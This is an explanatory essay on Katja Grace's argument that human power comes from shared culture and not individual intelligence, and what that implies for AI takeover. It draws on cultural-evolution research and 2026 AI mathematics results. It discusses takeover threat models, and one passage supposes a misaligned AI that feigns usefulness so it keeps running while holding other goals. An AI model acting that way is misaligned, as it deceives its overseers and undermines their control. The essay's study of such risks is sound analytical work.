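# "Human success isn't from individual intelligence": Katja Grace's argument against an easy AI takeover

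## What Grace argues

Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, thinks humans are powerful mainly because they share what they learn, save it up over generations and work together in large numbers. Introductions to existential risk from AI, the risk that AI systems wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future, often start with a different explanation. On that view, humans dominate the Earth, and the other apes do not, because humans are more intelligent, so if people build something more intelligent than themselves, it will come to dominate them. On Grace's account, a machine somewhat cleverer than any person would not get all of humanity's advantages just by being cleverer.

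Grace co-founded AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence and arguments about where AI is heading. Pillay (2024), in a profile of her for *TIME*, described one of the project's surveys, which questioned more than 2,700 AI researchers. Grace (2022) raised the objection about human success, along with more than a dozen others, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk). She posted the essay on the AI Impacts site on 31 August 2022, and it appeared on 14 October on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI debate one another. She wanted readers' responses to her arguments before reviewing the literature. She calls each hole she finds a "gap", meaning that she doesn't know what would fill it. She allows that someone else may know, and suspects that some of the gaps have good answers.

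### The basic case

Before criticising the argument for existential risk, Grace writes it out, drawing on her reading and many conversations with people in the field. She calls this version the basic case. In it, "superhuman AI" means a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human, not one more capable than all of humanity. This distinction is important. The case has three steps.

- **I.** Any superhuman AI system that people build will probably be goal-directed, which means roughly that it pushes toward particular outcomes. Such systems are worth money, training may produce them by accident, and some theoretical arguments suggest that a system with weak goals will come to pursue them more consistently.
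- **II.** The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad, for humans, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify human goals usefully or how to make a trained system adopt a chosen goal. Goals that are useful for a while and ruinous later seem easy to find: a machine that maximises a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had the influence to harm everyone else.
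- **III.** If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans.

Grace's argument about human success is part of her case against step III. She says that step could come true in two ways, and the basic case needs only one of them. In the first, superhuman AI rapidly destroys humanity. It might be extraordinarily good at designing technology or at scheming, or become so by repeatedly improving itself, or highly destructive ideas might be accessible to minds only mildly better than ours. In the second, AI systems gradually gain more power and resources than people, on average, because they are far more intelligent, and they eventually control the future. Either would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against human wishes.

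### The inference from human dominance

Both routes need a link between intelligence and power, and the basic case draws that link from a comparison between species. The argument is that humans beat other species by being smarter, so superhuman AI, which will be smarter than humans, will beat humans. Grace objects that this sets the bar at individual intelligence, the mental capacities of a single human, and then assumes that a machine over that bar can out-compete humans in general.

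Grace had already met sharper forms of the inference in a podcast interview, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021). Filan pointed out that evolution needed little time to get from apes to humans, and that humans build much taller things than apes do and use much more steel. This could mean that there is some fairly simple trick to being smart, and that a machine that was "10 good" would suddenly be "800 good" once a developer found the trick. Grace replied that humans may instead have pulled ahead of other apes by being good at communicating and building up culture. An AI with that skill could join the "giant pool of knowledge" that people already share. It might add to the pool faster than anyone else does, but it would find it hard to get ahead of all humanity.

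Filan also suggested that the gap between advanced AI and people might resemble the gap between people and dogs. He said he isn't very good at tricking people but has tricked dogs. Grace agreed that tricking humans may become that easy at some level of capability. But she said many animals can barely communicate and have few concepts, so fooling them may be a poor guide to fooling people, especially fooling everyone for a long time without getting caught.

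### The argument in seven points

By 2022 the reply had grown into an argument, which Grace sums up in seven points. In slightly plainer words:

1. A working connection with a large community of other intelligent beings, past and present, is probably a much bigger factor in human success than individual intelligence. This holds for the species and for single people.
2. Such a connection is therefore also likely to matter more than individual intelligence for the success of AI systems.
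3. AI systems may not have the same access to society's accumulated information, since people may learn some of it by living among others and not from the internet.
4. It is an open question whether AI systems will have the same affordances as humans. Affordances are what a society lets someone do, such as own property, earn a wage, vote, hold office or get a hearing.
5. Greater intelligence in a single entity will probably not produce accomplishments like a society's, unless the entity is itself society-scale, with a total output of mental work comparable to a whole society's.
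6. An entity with less than that to offer will probably gain influence by taking part in the economy. Building up a private stock of knowledge would be the odd choice.
7. If the earnings go to the owners of AI systems, there is less reason to expect the systems themselves to gain power step by step, and they are at a severe disadvantage relative to humans.

Grace concludes there is reason to expect that AI systems with around human-level cognitive performance will not destroy the world immediately or amass power as easily as one might imagine.

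Grace's claim about human history comes first and gets the most attention, but alone it supports neither half of her conclusion. If power comes from connection with a community, then a machine with excellent connections might do very well. Her argument against rapid destruction depends mostly on the point about scale. To argue against a gradual gain of power, she relies on the points about affordances and about who gets the money. The claim about history makes these points relevant, since someone who thinks that individual intelligence decides everything has no reason to ask about wages or legal rights.

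### Alice and Bob

Grace supports her claim about history mainly by comparing two imaginary people. Alice is a genius living in the Stone Age, and Bob is a person of average intelligence living in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can get drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. If individual intelligence were the source of human power, Alice would be the more powerful of the two, but she isn't. Intelligence probably did produce much of what Bob enjoys, but it was the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Grace writes that human-level intelligence on its own gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes".

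Part of Bob's advantage is inherited knowledge. People pass on skills and improve them over generations, until no one person could have invented the result. Researchers on cultural evolution call this process cumulative culture. Bob can use this knowledge without understanding it. Much of it is in books, but some is in habits, customs and objects. A factory's owner, for example, benefits from all the thinking that went into building it, even if the owner has no written record of that thinking.

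Coordination is a separate advantage. The most Alice can draw on might be an occasional meeting of several tribes, with some trade. Bob has instant messaging, banks and the internet, and far more people to coordinate with. Even with a complete library of modern engineering, Alice couldn't get a drink from another continent, because she would also need ships, sellers and somebody willing to take her money. Coordination might itself be a product of past inventions, and so of intelligence and communication. Grace leaves that question open, since either way the source of Bob's power lies outside his own head.

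The distinction matters for AI. A machine can acquire a great deal of inherited knowledge by reading, but whether it can coordinate with human society depends partly on how people respond to it, which reading can't determine.

Alice and Bob differ in both intelligence and society, so Grace adds a comparison that holds society fixed. She says geniuses today live basically like average people today, "give or take". Together the two comparisons make a decent case that, among humans, the society people are born into matters far more than their intelligence. Because both comparisons are between humans, they are weak evidence about a mind as far above Bob as Bob is above a dog. Grace doesn't need stronger evidence about such a mind, because her definition of superhuman AI is modest. She cites a standard book on cultural evolution for the research behind her claim, but admits she had not read it.

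Grace then considers a machine in Bob's place that is twice as smart as any human and is granted every privilege by society. Bob's labour buys him a tiny piece of what his society has accumulated, and the machine's labour would buy a larger piece of the same stock, which is on sale to everyone. Its technology would not be twice as good, because a single person adds essentially nothing to technology, and twice that is still essentially nothing. Grace thinks people who imagine one clever machine quickly inventing better weapons than humanity has are confusing the actions of a human with those of a human society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. The machine would also have little reason to withdraw and build up a rival stock of knowledge, just as a household today has little reason to when it could sell its labour instead.

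She allows exceptions where an achievement depends on the few most capable people in a field, or where few people work on the problem. In these cases, a machine might get far ahead of humanity by being better than one person. For example, if several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve a 10, then human society as a whole can't solve a 10 either. The first AI to solve one has passed all of society while only slightly passing the best human.

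### What she claims and what she concedes

Grace says outright that intellect helps, and her story about Bob has generations of intelligent people in it. But she holds that *individual* intelligence is not the main source of human power. She uses this claim about why humans succeeded to argue for a prediction that a slightly superhuman AI will not quickly take over.

A reader can accept Grace's account of human success and still reject her prediction about AI. Someone who thinks humans succeeded entirely by pooling knowledge may expect AI systems to pool it better than humans did. A person who credits the human brain with everything might still expect a slightly superhuman machine to need decades to take over, because factories and laws would slow it down. Evidence about human evolution can therefore strengthen or weaken Grace's argument without settling whether it is right.

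Grace gives the first of these replies a lot of credit. Her best guess is that AI systems "easily do better than humans" at extracting information from humanity's stockpile, and at coordinating, which would put them in an even better position to compete than the individual-intelligence picture suggests. If this is right, she adds, "perhaps this misunderstanding makes little difference to the outcomes of the argument". Her summary also concedes that putting connection ahead of individual intelligence "probably leaves AI systems at least as likely to outperform humans". So she doesn't expect AI systems to be held back by being bad at learning or cooperating. Any protection would have to come from their limited scale, from information they can't get at, or from what people decline to give them.

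She also limits the claim about scale to a small number of systems. A set of AI systems that together are more capable than a large number of people could still make great progress. The prediction also concerns a stage of development that might be short. In a fast takeoff, AI would go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within months or less, and we can learn little about vastly superhuman systems from the example of Alice and Bob. Elsewhere in the essay, Grace says she knows of no strong reason to expect a fast takeoff.

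For each gap, Grace describes a world in which it matters. In the world for this gap, somewhat superhuman AI systems do impressive work, and each contributes more to technology than the best human geniuses do. But none contributes more than the whole of society, or enough to greatly expand what it is able to do. The systems lack information, rights and access to positions of power. Many different actors buy their work and the proceeds go to their human owners, so the systems have no wealth of their own, and they generally have no technology that others lack. Grace adds that the systems will keep getting stronger, and allows that they might take power in the long run if nothing else about their position changes.

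Grace concludes the whole essay in the same tone, finding quite a few gaps in the basic case for existential risk from AI. She guesses that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions to make the risk "a reasonable concern", but she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### The 2023 restatement

In a June 2023 interview for Hear This Idea, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*, she said that "truly superhuman" leaves too much unspecified, and that she had begun to think in terms of cognitive labour, the total mental work going toward different goals. At present, every human has some to use or sell. AI will add a huge amount more and distribute it differently. If more cognitive labour goes toward making X happen than toward making Y happen, then, ignoring all other resources, we should expect X in the end.

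This is a better question than whether a machine is smarter than a person, because it includes considerations that the comparison between species leaves out. A misaligned AI system, meaning one whose goals conflict with human ones, may be very intelligent and still account for a small share of the total cognitive labour. Other AI may be working for humans as a tool, including to keep dangerous systems in check. And a misaligned system that has to be useful so that people keep running it spends most of its thought on their goals, whatever it hopes to do later. In the slides *Will AI end everything?*, Grace breaks the question down similarly, asking how much new cognitive labour there will be and how much of it AI agents will have. The answers could still be bad for humans.

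In the same interview Grace said that none of her counterarguments is conclusive. The last time she had "sort of calculated things somewhat and guessed somewhat", she got about a 19% chance of the world being destroyed. She said she would maybe go higher, though she wondered if that was just visceral fear. One reason for going higher was the pandemic, because she would never have predicted beforehand that people would be so slow to wear good masks.

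Her other published estimates suggest that she doesn't rely heavily on the argument from human success. In *AI Probability Trees*, part of a series of interviews with AI experts, she estimates that agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues its own goals, achieves those goals in 90% of worlds. Many goals don't require overpowering humanity, but 90% is still high for someone who has given so many reasons why AI systems might not get their way. She also estimates a 50% chance that, in worlds with agentic AI, bad goals will claim most AI-controlled resources. She hasn't dropped the worry since. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) recommended a podcast that the journalist Ben Bradford had made from her case for existential risk.

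## Does human power come from culture or from intelligence?

Grace wrote that she could not see how her claim about human success could be false. In support, she cites *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Research by Henrich and others makes a strong case that people can't work out alone most of what they need to know to survive, but a weaker one that individual intelligence therefore matters little.

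### Two accounts of one species

By 5,000 years ago humans lived in almost every land habitat on Earth, and local genetic change had played only a small part in getting them there. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that people can live in so many habitats because they learn from one another. They reject the usual explanation, that people are smart enough to adapt anywhere, arguing that nobody is nearly that smart.

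They were answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued a year earlier in *The cognitive niche* that humans live by reasoning about cause and effect and by cooperating. Plants and animals defend themselves with poison, armour and speed, and these defences change only over many generations, while a person can think up a new trap within a lifetime. On Pinker's account, reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together, and each made the other two more valuable. Know-how is ideal for trading, for example, because you can teach somebody to fish without forgetting how yourself. Separate cultures mostly result from this process, as groups that lose touch accumulate different knowledge and customs. Pinker thinks it unnecessary to give cultural evolution a primary role in explaining the human mind.

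Boyd and colleagues give culture a much larger role. They accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but they think the decisive change was an ability to copy others accurately, which let small improvements build up. The growing stock of useful information then favoured bigger brains that could store and use it, so human intelligence is partly an effect of culture.

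They also think that Pinker's side misunderstands how copying helps. Suppose it only saves people from having to learn for themselves. As copying spreads, more people copy someone who was also copying. Their information gets older and fits current conditions less well, until this loss cancels the saving. In the mathematical models, the average person ends up no better off than in a population where nobody copies. Culture helps a population only if it also improves what there is to learn, for instance by letting each generation tinker with a good bow instead of designing one from scratch.

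The two accounts differ on how well people understand their own techniques. Boyd and colleagues expect many useful practices that nobody can explain. Their examples include Fijian food taboos, which keep pregnant women from eating fish that may be toxic. The women share the taboos but give quite different reasons for them. Pinker's favourite cases involve more insight. He quotes an account of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who had dug several holes without finding an armadillo. One of them tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others listened at the surface for the noise. They dug where they heard it and found the animal.

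People clearly rely on both culture and individual reasoning. Even on Pinker's account, language and cooperation explain most of human success, so a solitary genius wouldn't get far. But he gives individual reasoning much more credit than Grace does, and a reader who agrees with him should expect a cleverer machine to improvise more than she suggests.

### Stranded explorers

Robert Boyd and colleagues test this with cases of European explorers who ran out of supplies in places where local people were living well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. He had a select crew, an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, where the local name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". When food ran short, the men tried to walk out. Boyd writes in *Culture*, an essay for the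 Leakey Foundation, that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a place where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years.

To live there, the crew would have needed tailored caribou-skin clothing, snow houses with entrance tunnels that kept in heat, and stone lamps that burned seal fat. They would also have had to hunt seals through the ice. An Inuit hunter found a breathing hole under the snow, probed its shape with a curved piece of antler, laid some down over the opening and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, the Inuit who lived there, and they taught him to make clothes from animal skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the Northwest Passage.

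Franklin's men had plenty of culture, but it was wrong for the place. They were also sick, perhaps partly from lead in their tinned food, and there were 129 of them to feed in a region where Inuit groups were small. Their deaths are therefore a poor measure of what healthy people could have invented. The comparison with Amundsen is better evidence, since his crew had teachers and there is no reason to think his men were cleverer than Franklin's. Still, it took human minds to learn so much from those teachers in two winters. Intelligence was not enough to save Franklin, but everyone in the story had a lot of it, so we can't tell from the story how much it contributed.

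The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a clearer case because they were used to living in the Arctic. In the 1820s an epidemic killed their older, knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The group lost kayaks, bows and arrows, and the leister, a three-pronged fishing spear. The survivors remembered these things, but for about 40 years nobody could work out how to make them, even though the streams were full of fish. Inuit from Baffin Island reintroduced the tools when they arrived around 1862.

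### How a population can lose a skill

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of such losses to explain a much larger one in Tasmania. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the Tasmanian archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more.

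In the model, N people learn a skill such as making nets, and all of them try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, and the most likely result is worse than the original by α. Results also vary, with a spread set by β, so a few learners surpass the person they copied, through luck or experiment. Henrich draws the results from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average lies βε above its peak, where ε is about 0.577. The best of N draws lies, on average, β(ε + ln N) above the peak.

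If the curve for the present generation peaks at a skill of *a*, then:

- average skill today is *a* + βε;
- the best person's expected skill is *a* + β(ε + ln N);
- the next generation copies that person imperfectly, so its average is *a* + β(ε + ln N) − α + βε.

Subtracting today's average from the next generation's gives the equation in Henrich's paper:

change in average skill = −α + β(ε + ln N)

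A larger population helps because its most skilled member is likely to be further above the average, which gives everyone a better person to copy. Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which happens at a critical number of learners, N* = e^(α/β − ε). If α is seven times β, this is e^6.423, or about 616 people. With fewer learners, the skill decays.

Those 616 are only the learners. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians and got N = 1,000 by leaving out children and counting one sex, since men and women did different work. Also leaving out older people, who rarely take up new practices, gave 800. By the same proportions, 616 learners would imply a total population of roughly 2,500 to 3,100.

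Harder skills need many more people. If α is eight times β, the critical number rises to about 1,674, so a fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 would turn slow improvement into decay. A skill for which α is only seven times β would keep improving, but more slowly. This fits Henrich's reading of the archaeology, in which Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools vanished.

Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities. His model therefore shows that equally able people can end up with very unequal technology, as Grace's argument requires. But he notes that α and β depend partly on the minds of the learners. Suppose that better learners lower the ratio of α to β from seven to five. The critical number then drops from 616 to 83, so a moderate improvement in individual ability has about the same effect as having seven times as many people. The model,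 which people usually cite for the importance of culture, therefore also implies that intelligence is very valuable.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejected the link between population size and technology. It objected to Henrich's assumption that learners can find and copy the best person. If people only copy their parents, or only follow the majority, population size makes no difference. The paper also cited field studies that found no significant relationship between a group's population and the complexity of its technology.

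Henrich, Boyd and colleagues pointed out in their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the 2004 paper had already accounted for learning from parents. If people copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the rate of change shrinks by the factor *p*, but the critical number stays the same unless *p* is zero. In response to the field studies, they said that the theory is about how many people share information, and a census of one group leaves out the neighbours its members learn from. That is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because few studies can measure how many people share information.

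The other evidence is mixed. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, had earlier found that Henrich's model largely held up under more conservative assumptions. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 farming and herding groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a paper-plane experiment in which larger groups did worse. Flight distances improved over the generations when participants learned from one earlier person, but not when they learned from two or four, perhaps because the extra examples overloaded their memory. The paper also cites a review that casts doubt on whether Tasmanian culture became simpler at all, since the islanders still made stone tools,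 clothes and canoes.

Grace's argument depends on people inheriting most of what makes them powerful. It would not be much weaker if she were wrong in this dispute and population size didn't determine how fast that inheritance grows.

### Why chimpanzees can't join in

A more serious objection is that culture itself depends on individual intelligence. Boyd and colleagues concede that chimpanzees "cannot be socialized to become humans", despite earnest efforts. A chimpanzee raised among people is exposed to human knowledge but does not acquire human technology. Something in the individual brain must therefore distinguish both Franklin and the Netsilik from chimpanzees, whatever explains the difference between the two groups of humans.

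In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tried to find out what that something is. They gave the same 16 kinds of task to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Physical tasks covered space, quantities and causes, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one. Social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on the physical and social tasks.

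| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at the physical tasks overall, but far better at the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that children later use these skills to acquire most of their other abilities. They acknowledge that the human speciality might instead be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, because the children also did better on several tasks that involved inferring a cause. That reading would be compatible with Pinker's view.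 Using human experimenters may have put the apes at a disadvantage, although the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects. A test of two-year-olds also can't rule out differences in general intelligence that appear later in childhood.

Even on the authors' preferred reading, being good at learning from others is a mental capacity of one person, so it is part of individual intelligence as Grace's essay defines it. Choosing between culture and intelligence is therefore misleading when comparing species. Humans can have cumulative culture and chimpanzees can't because their brains differ, but culture explains most of what a person with a human brain can do.

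François Chollet, an AI researcher, made a similar argument five years before Grace. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he wrote that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in civilisation, and that people with extremely high IQs mostly lead unremarkable lives. He went further than Grace and concluded that an AI would not set off an intelligence explosion by improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI takeover, published a reply within weeks. He argued that comparing humans with each other hides how much brains matter, because human brains are so similar. Human and chimpanzee brains differ much more, he argued, and humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees.

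Yudkowsky's point weakens Chollet's conclusion more than Grace's. The ability to build up culture is a threshold that separates humans from chimpanzees, and the slightly superhuman machines Grace has in mind would be on our side of it. There may be another threshold above us that matters just as much, but nobody can check because no living species is past it.

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, used the cultural explanation to argue against expecting a sudden leap in AI. In *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he observed that animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die. Once humans could pass on what they learned, each generation started far ahead of the last, and human abilities grew rapidly without any comparable change in the brain. That was a one-time gain from no longer losing most of what each generation learned.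 Pope sees no similar gain left for AI developers, because they already train their systems on what humanity has written down. He still thinks a fast takeoff could happen for other reasons.

This answers Filan's suggestion that a machine might suddenly acquire whatever simple trick separates humans from apes. If the trick was sharing knowledge, AI systems got much of the benefit when they learned to use human text. The argument would fail if a comparable amount of knowledge were still being wasted, for instance if AI systems worked out a lot while in use and no later system learned from it. Grace argues more cautiously that even if one powerful change in the brain did separate us from chimpanzees, she sees no reason why AI researchers should find it just as their machines reach human level.

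### What high intelligence buys today

Grace's other evidence compares people within the same society. She says geniuses today live much like everyone else, and cites figures suggesting that people with an IQ of 130, roughly the top 2%, earn about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". The Manhattan Project took years even with John von Neumann, a scientist famous for his intelligence, working on it.

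Income is a poor measure of what intelligence accomplishes, though. A scientist on an ordinary salary may make a discovery that changes millions of lives, and by Grace's account most of the value of intellectual work goes to society. The figures better support the narrower claim that clever people don't usually turn their cleverness into personal wealth or control. They are also averages, so they reveal little about the few most capable people in a field.

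Grace anticipates an objection like Yudkowsky's, that humans are too alike for such comparisons to show what a much larger gap would do. She answers with chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. She puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points, and the gap between amateur play and random moves at perhaps 400 to 2,800, relying on guesses from an online forum. The human range would then be about 0.7 to 5 times the gap between amateur play and random moves. By her account, computers also took decades to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and beating the world champion only in 1997.

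This is decent evidence that people differ a lot in performance at a difficult mental task. It is weaker evidence about differences in their brains, because the best players have studied for years and learned from generations of earlier players. Chess also provides an argument against Grace. Under the Elo formula, a player who is 2,000 points behind can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. So in a direct contest with fixed rules and equal pieces, a skill gap within the human range can leave the weaker side with almost no chance. Grace's argument depends on the pursuit of power being different from chess, with money, allies and social standing mattering enough to offset a difference in skill. The income figures suggest that this is true at an IQ of 130, but they don't show how far beyond that it holds.

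## Can one AI match a society?

Grace thinks people who fear a single clever machine make a mistake about scale. She writes that anyone who expects such a machine to make better weapons than the Manhattan Project's hundred thousand people did is "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

Suppose each of the Manhattan Project's 100,000 workers contributed one unit of work, and the units simply add up. An AI that does the work of ten people raises the total to 100,010, or by 0.01%. If the project would have taken three years, it would finish about two and a half hours early. To halve the time, the AI would have to do the work of another 100,000 people. To finish the project in a four-hour afternoon, it would have to do the work of more than 650 million.

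The sum works well for most of the project's workers, who built and ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium, but badly for the people in charge. Grace finds it plausible that without some particular people the project would have taken twice as many person-years, and she suspects that they were mostly running things and not doing the science. By the same arithmetic, such a person would have been worth 100,000 workers. This concedes a lot, because a good manager gets more out of everyone else's work, and an AI in that job could matter far more than its share of the thinking would suggest, although people would have to give it the job.

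### When only the best mind counts

Grace makes an exception for very hard mathematics problems. The Manhattan Project depended roughly on the sum of its participants' abilities, but solving one of these problems depends on the ability of the best person working on it, so a thousand people who can each solve problems of difficulty 5 can't together solve one of difficulty 10.

Having more people helps little with this kind of task. In Henrich's model of skill, where β measures how much people vary, having ten times as many people raises the skill of the best person by only β × ln 10, or about 2.3β. If mathematical talent varied in this way, a machine 2.3β better than the best living mathematician would be about as good as the best mathematician from ten Earths. Nobody knows whether talent follows this curve, but adding people raises the maximum slowly on any curve where extreme talent is at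 least as rare.

Results tend to depend on the sum of people's abilities when the work can be divided into pieces that many of them could do, as in construction, farming or running a large medical trial. They tend to depend on the maximum ability when one success is enough and no amount of ordinary effort produces it, as in proving a theorem or finding a hidden flaw in a code that everyone else thinks is secure. Many projects need both. The atomic bomb needed a few very good ideas and then many factory workers, so a machine with better ideas would still have had to wait for the factories.

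### Mathematics in 2026

Grace's exception is no longer hypothetical. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, an internal model at the AI company OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, in September 2026. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, and people had solved only one of the others. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude.

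The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge published the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

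No human had managed this in 167 years, so the relevant comparison on this problem is with the whole of humanity, and AI did better. It also happened suddenly, and much earlier than expected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 2035 just before the announcement. This suddenness is a worrying feature of tasks that depend on the maximum ability rather than the sum, because a system just short of the necessary ability may produce no visible results, whereas you can watch the machines' share of a sum grow.

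It is harder to say that one AI produced the Riemann proof alone. Alpöge writes that he had the idea of combining two quite different methods, which already worked together in a simplified setting, and guided the work to the right setting for the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine article in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. So the Riemann proof is evidence about what an expert can do with a very strong AI, while the October results are better evidence about what AI can do with little help.

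Grace had expected such partnerships to matter. She argued that "human-level" is a moving target, because the people competing with an AI agent will have AI tools too, and that people with tools might perform almost as well as the agents on large, important tasks. Alpöge's account partly supports her, since his guidance mattered, but he also describes falling behind near the end. In chess, human help was useful to computers for a while, but eventually it stopped helping.

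The proof also depended heavily on a community, as Grace's first premise would predict. In Torres's summary, Kakaes also quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Alpöge's own timeline begins on 6 October with a result that OpenAI, his employer's rival, had just announced, and ends with the full proof 41 days later, on 16 November. Checking the proof relied on Mathlib, which many volunteers had built. Quanta Magazine also describes earlier human work on fluids, including Hou and Luo's 2013 computer simulation of a flow that might break down.

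A genius in the Stone Age could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and neither could Claude without the mathematics it inherited. Grace is right that shared knowledge matters this much. But she used its importance to argue that one contributor will add very little to it, and Claude's contribution here was enormous. One contributor can add a lot when the remaining step is very hard and everything leading up to it is in print.

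Williams writes that the proof's 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written. Much of it may be padding, and Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument massively. Still, writing formal proofs is cumulative work, and in this one narrow field a single project produced more than a whole society of experts had. "Claude" is the name of a model, and Anthropic can run any number of copies at once, so a result credited to Claude could come from one copy or from thousands. Grace's contrast between an individual and a society therefore fits people much better than software.

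None of this gave Claude control over anything. A published proof becomes shared knowledge, as Grace expected most of AI systems' intellectual work to do. A secret way of breaking codes would be different, because its owner could use it before anyone else knew. Outperforming the best human gives an AI power only if the result is useful for gaining power and other people don't get it too.

Mathematics may also be a special case. A computer can check a proof, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and reward the ones that work. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to work for anything with a definite test, including building better AI. Williams thinks Yudkowsky may be right, but can also imagine a world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Taking over a country is much more like planning a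 wedding than proving a theorem, because success depends on many people doing what you want and you can't practise it a million times.

### Prizes nobody has found yet

Nate Soares, who was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when Grace's essay appeared, replied to this part of it that "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist". A ribosome is a tiny machine in a living cell that builds proteins from genetic instructions. Ribosomes prove that molecular factories are possible and can run on ordinary materials. Soares's thought is that people can't yet design such factories for any purpose they choose mainly because they don't understand how. A mind that did understand might gain an enormous technological advantage without first acquiring a hundred thousand workers.

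This reply contradicts Grace's premise about scale. On this view, the most important technologies are like the Riemann hypothesis, where one sufficiently good mind beats any number of slightly worse ones. Soares also remarked that humans can't combine to form superintelligent corporations. A machine might therefore out-think society without matching its total labour.

But ribosomes show only that such a machine is possible, not that anyone could design one mostly by thinking, because evolution produced them through an immense number of trials on real chemistry. Proteins offer Soares somewhat better support, since AI can now predict the shapes of many of them without a new experiment for each. However, that AI learned from decades of laboratory measurements. The most important question here is probably how much physical trial and error a much better mind could skip. Results in pure mathematics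 can't answer it, because mathematics needs almost no physical trial and error.

### Developers won't stop at slightly superhuman

Grace's argument is about systems somewhat more capable than the best human. The AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein objected in October 2022 that it should also consider the systems that come later. They expect developers to keep building more capable systems until some could overpower humanity, even if the first superhuman ones could not. Some things people want, such as preventing all diseases, are very hard to achieve, and competition makes other goals harder over time. An AI that places advertisements well might win an election for one party, but once the other party has one too, each will want a system that can win against an opponent with a powerful AI.

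They don't think people would knowingly build a machine that would ruin them. They worry that methods for controlling AI could work well up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail, or that things could get worse too gradually for anyone to notice in time.

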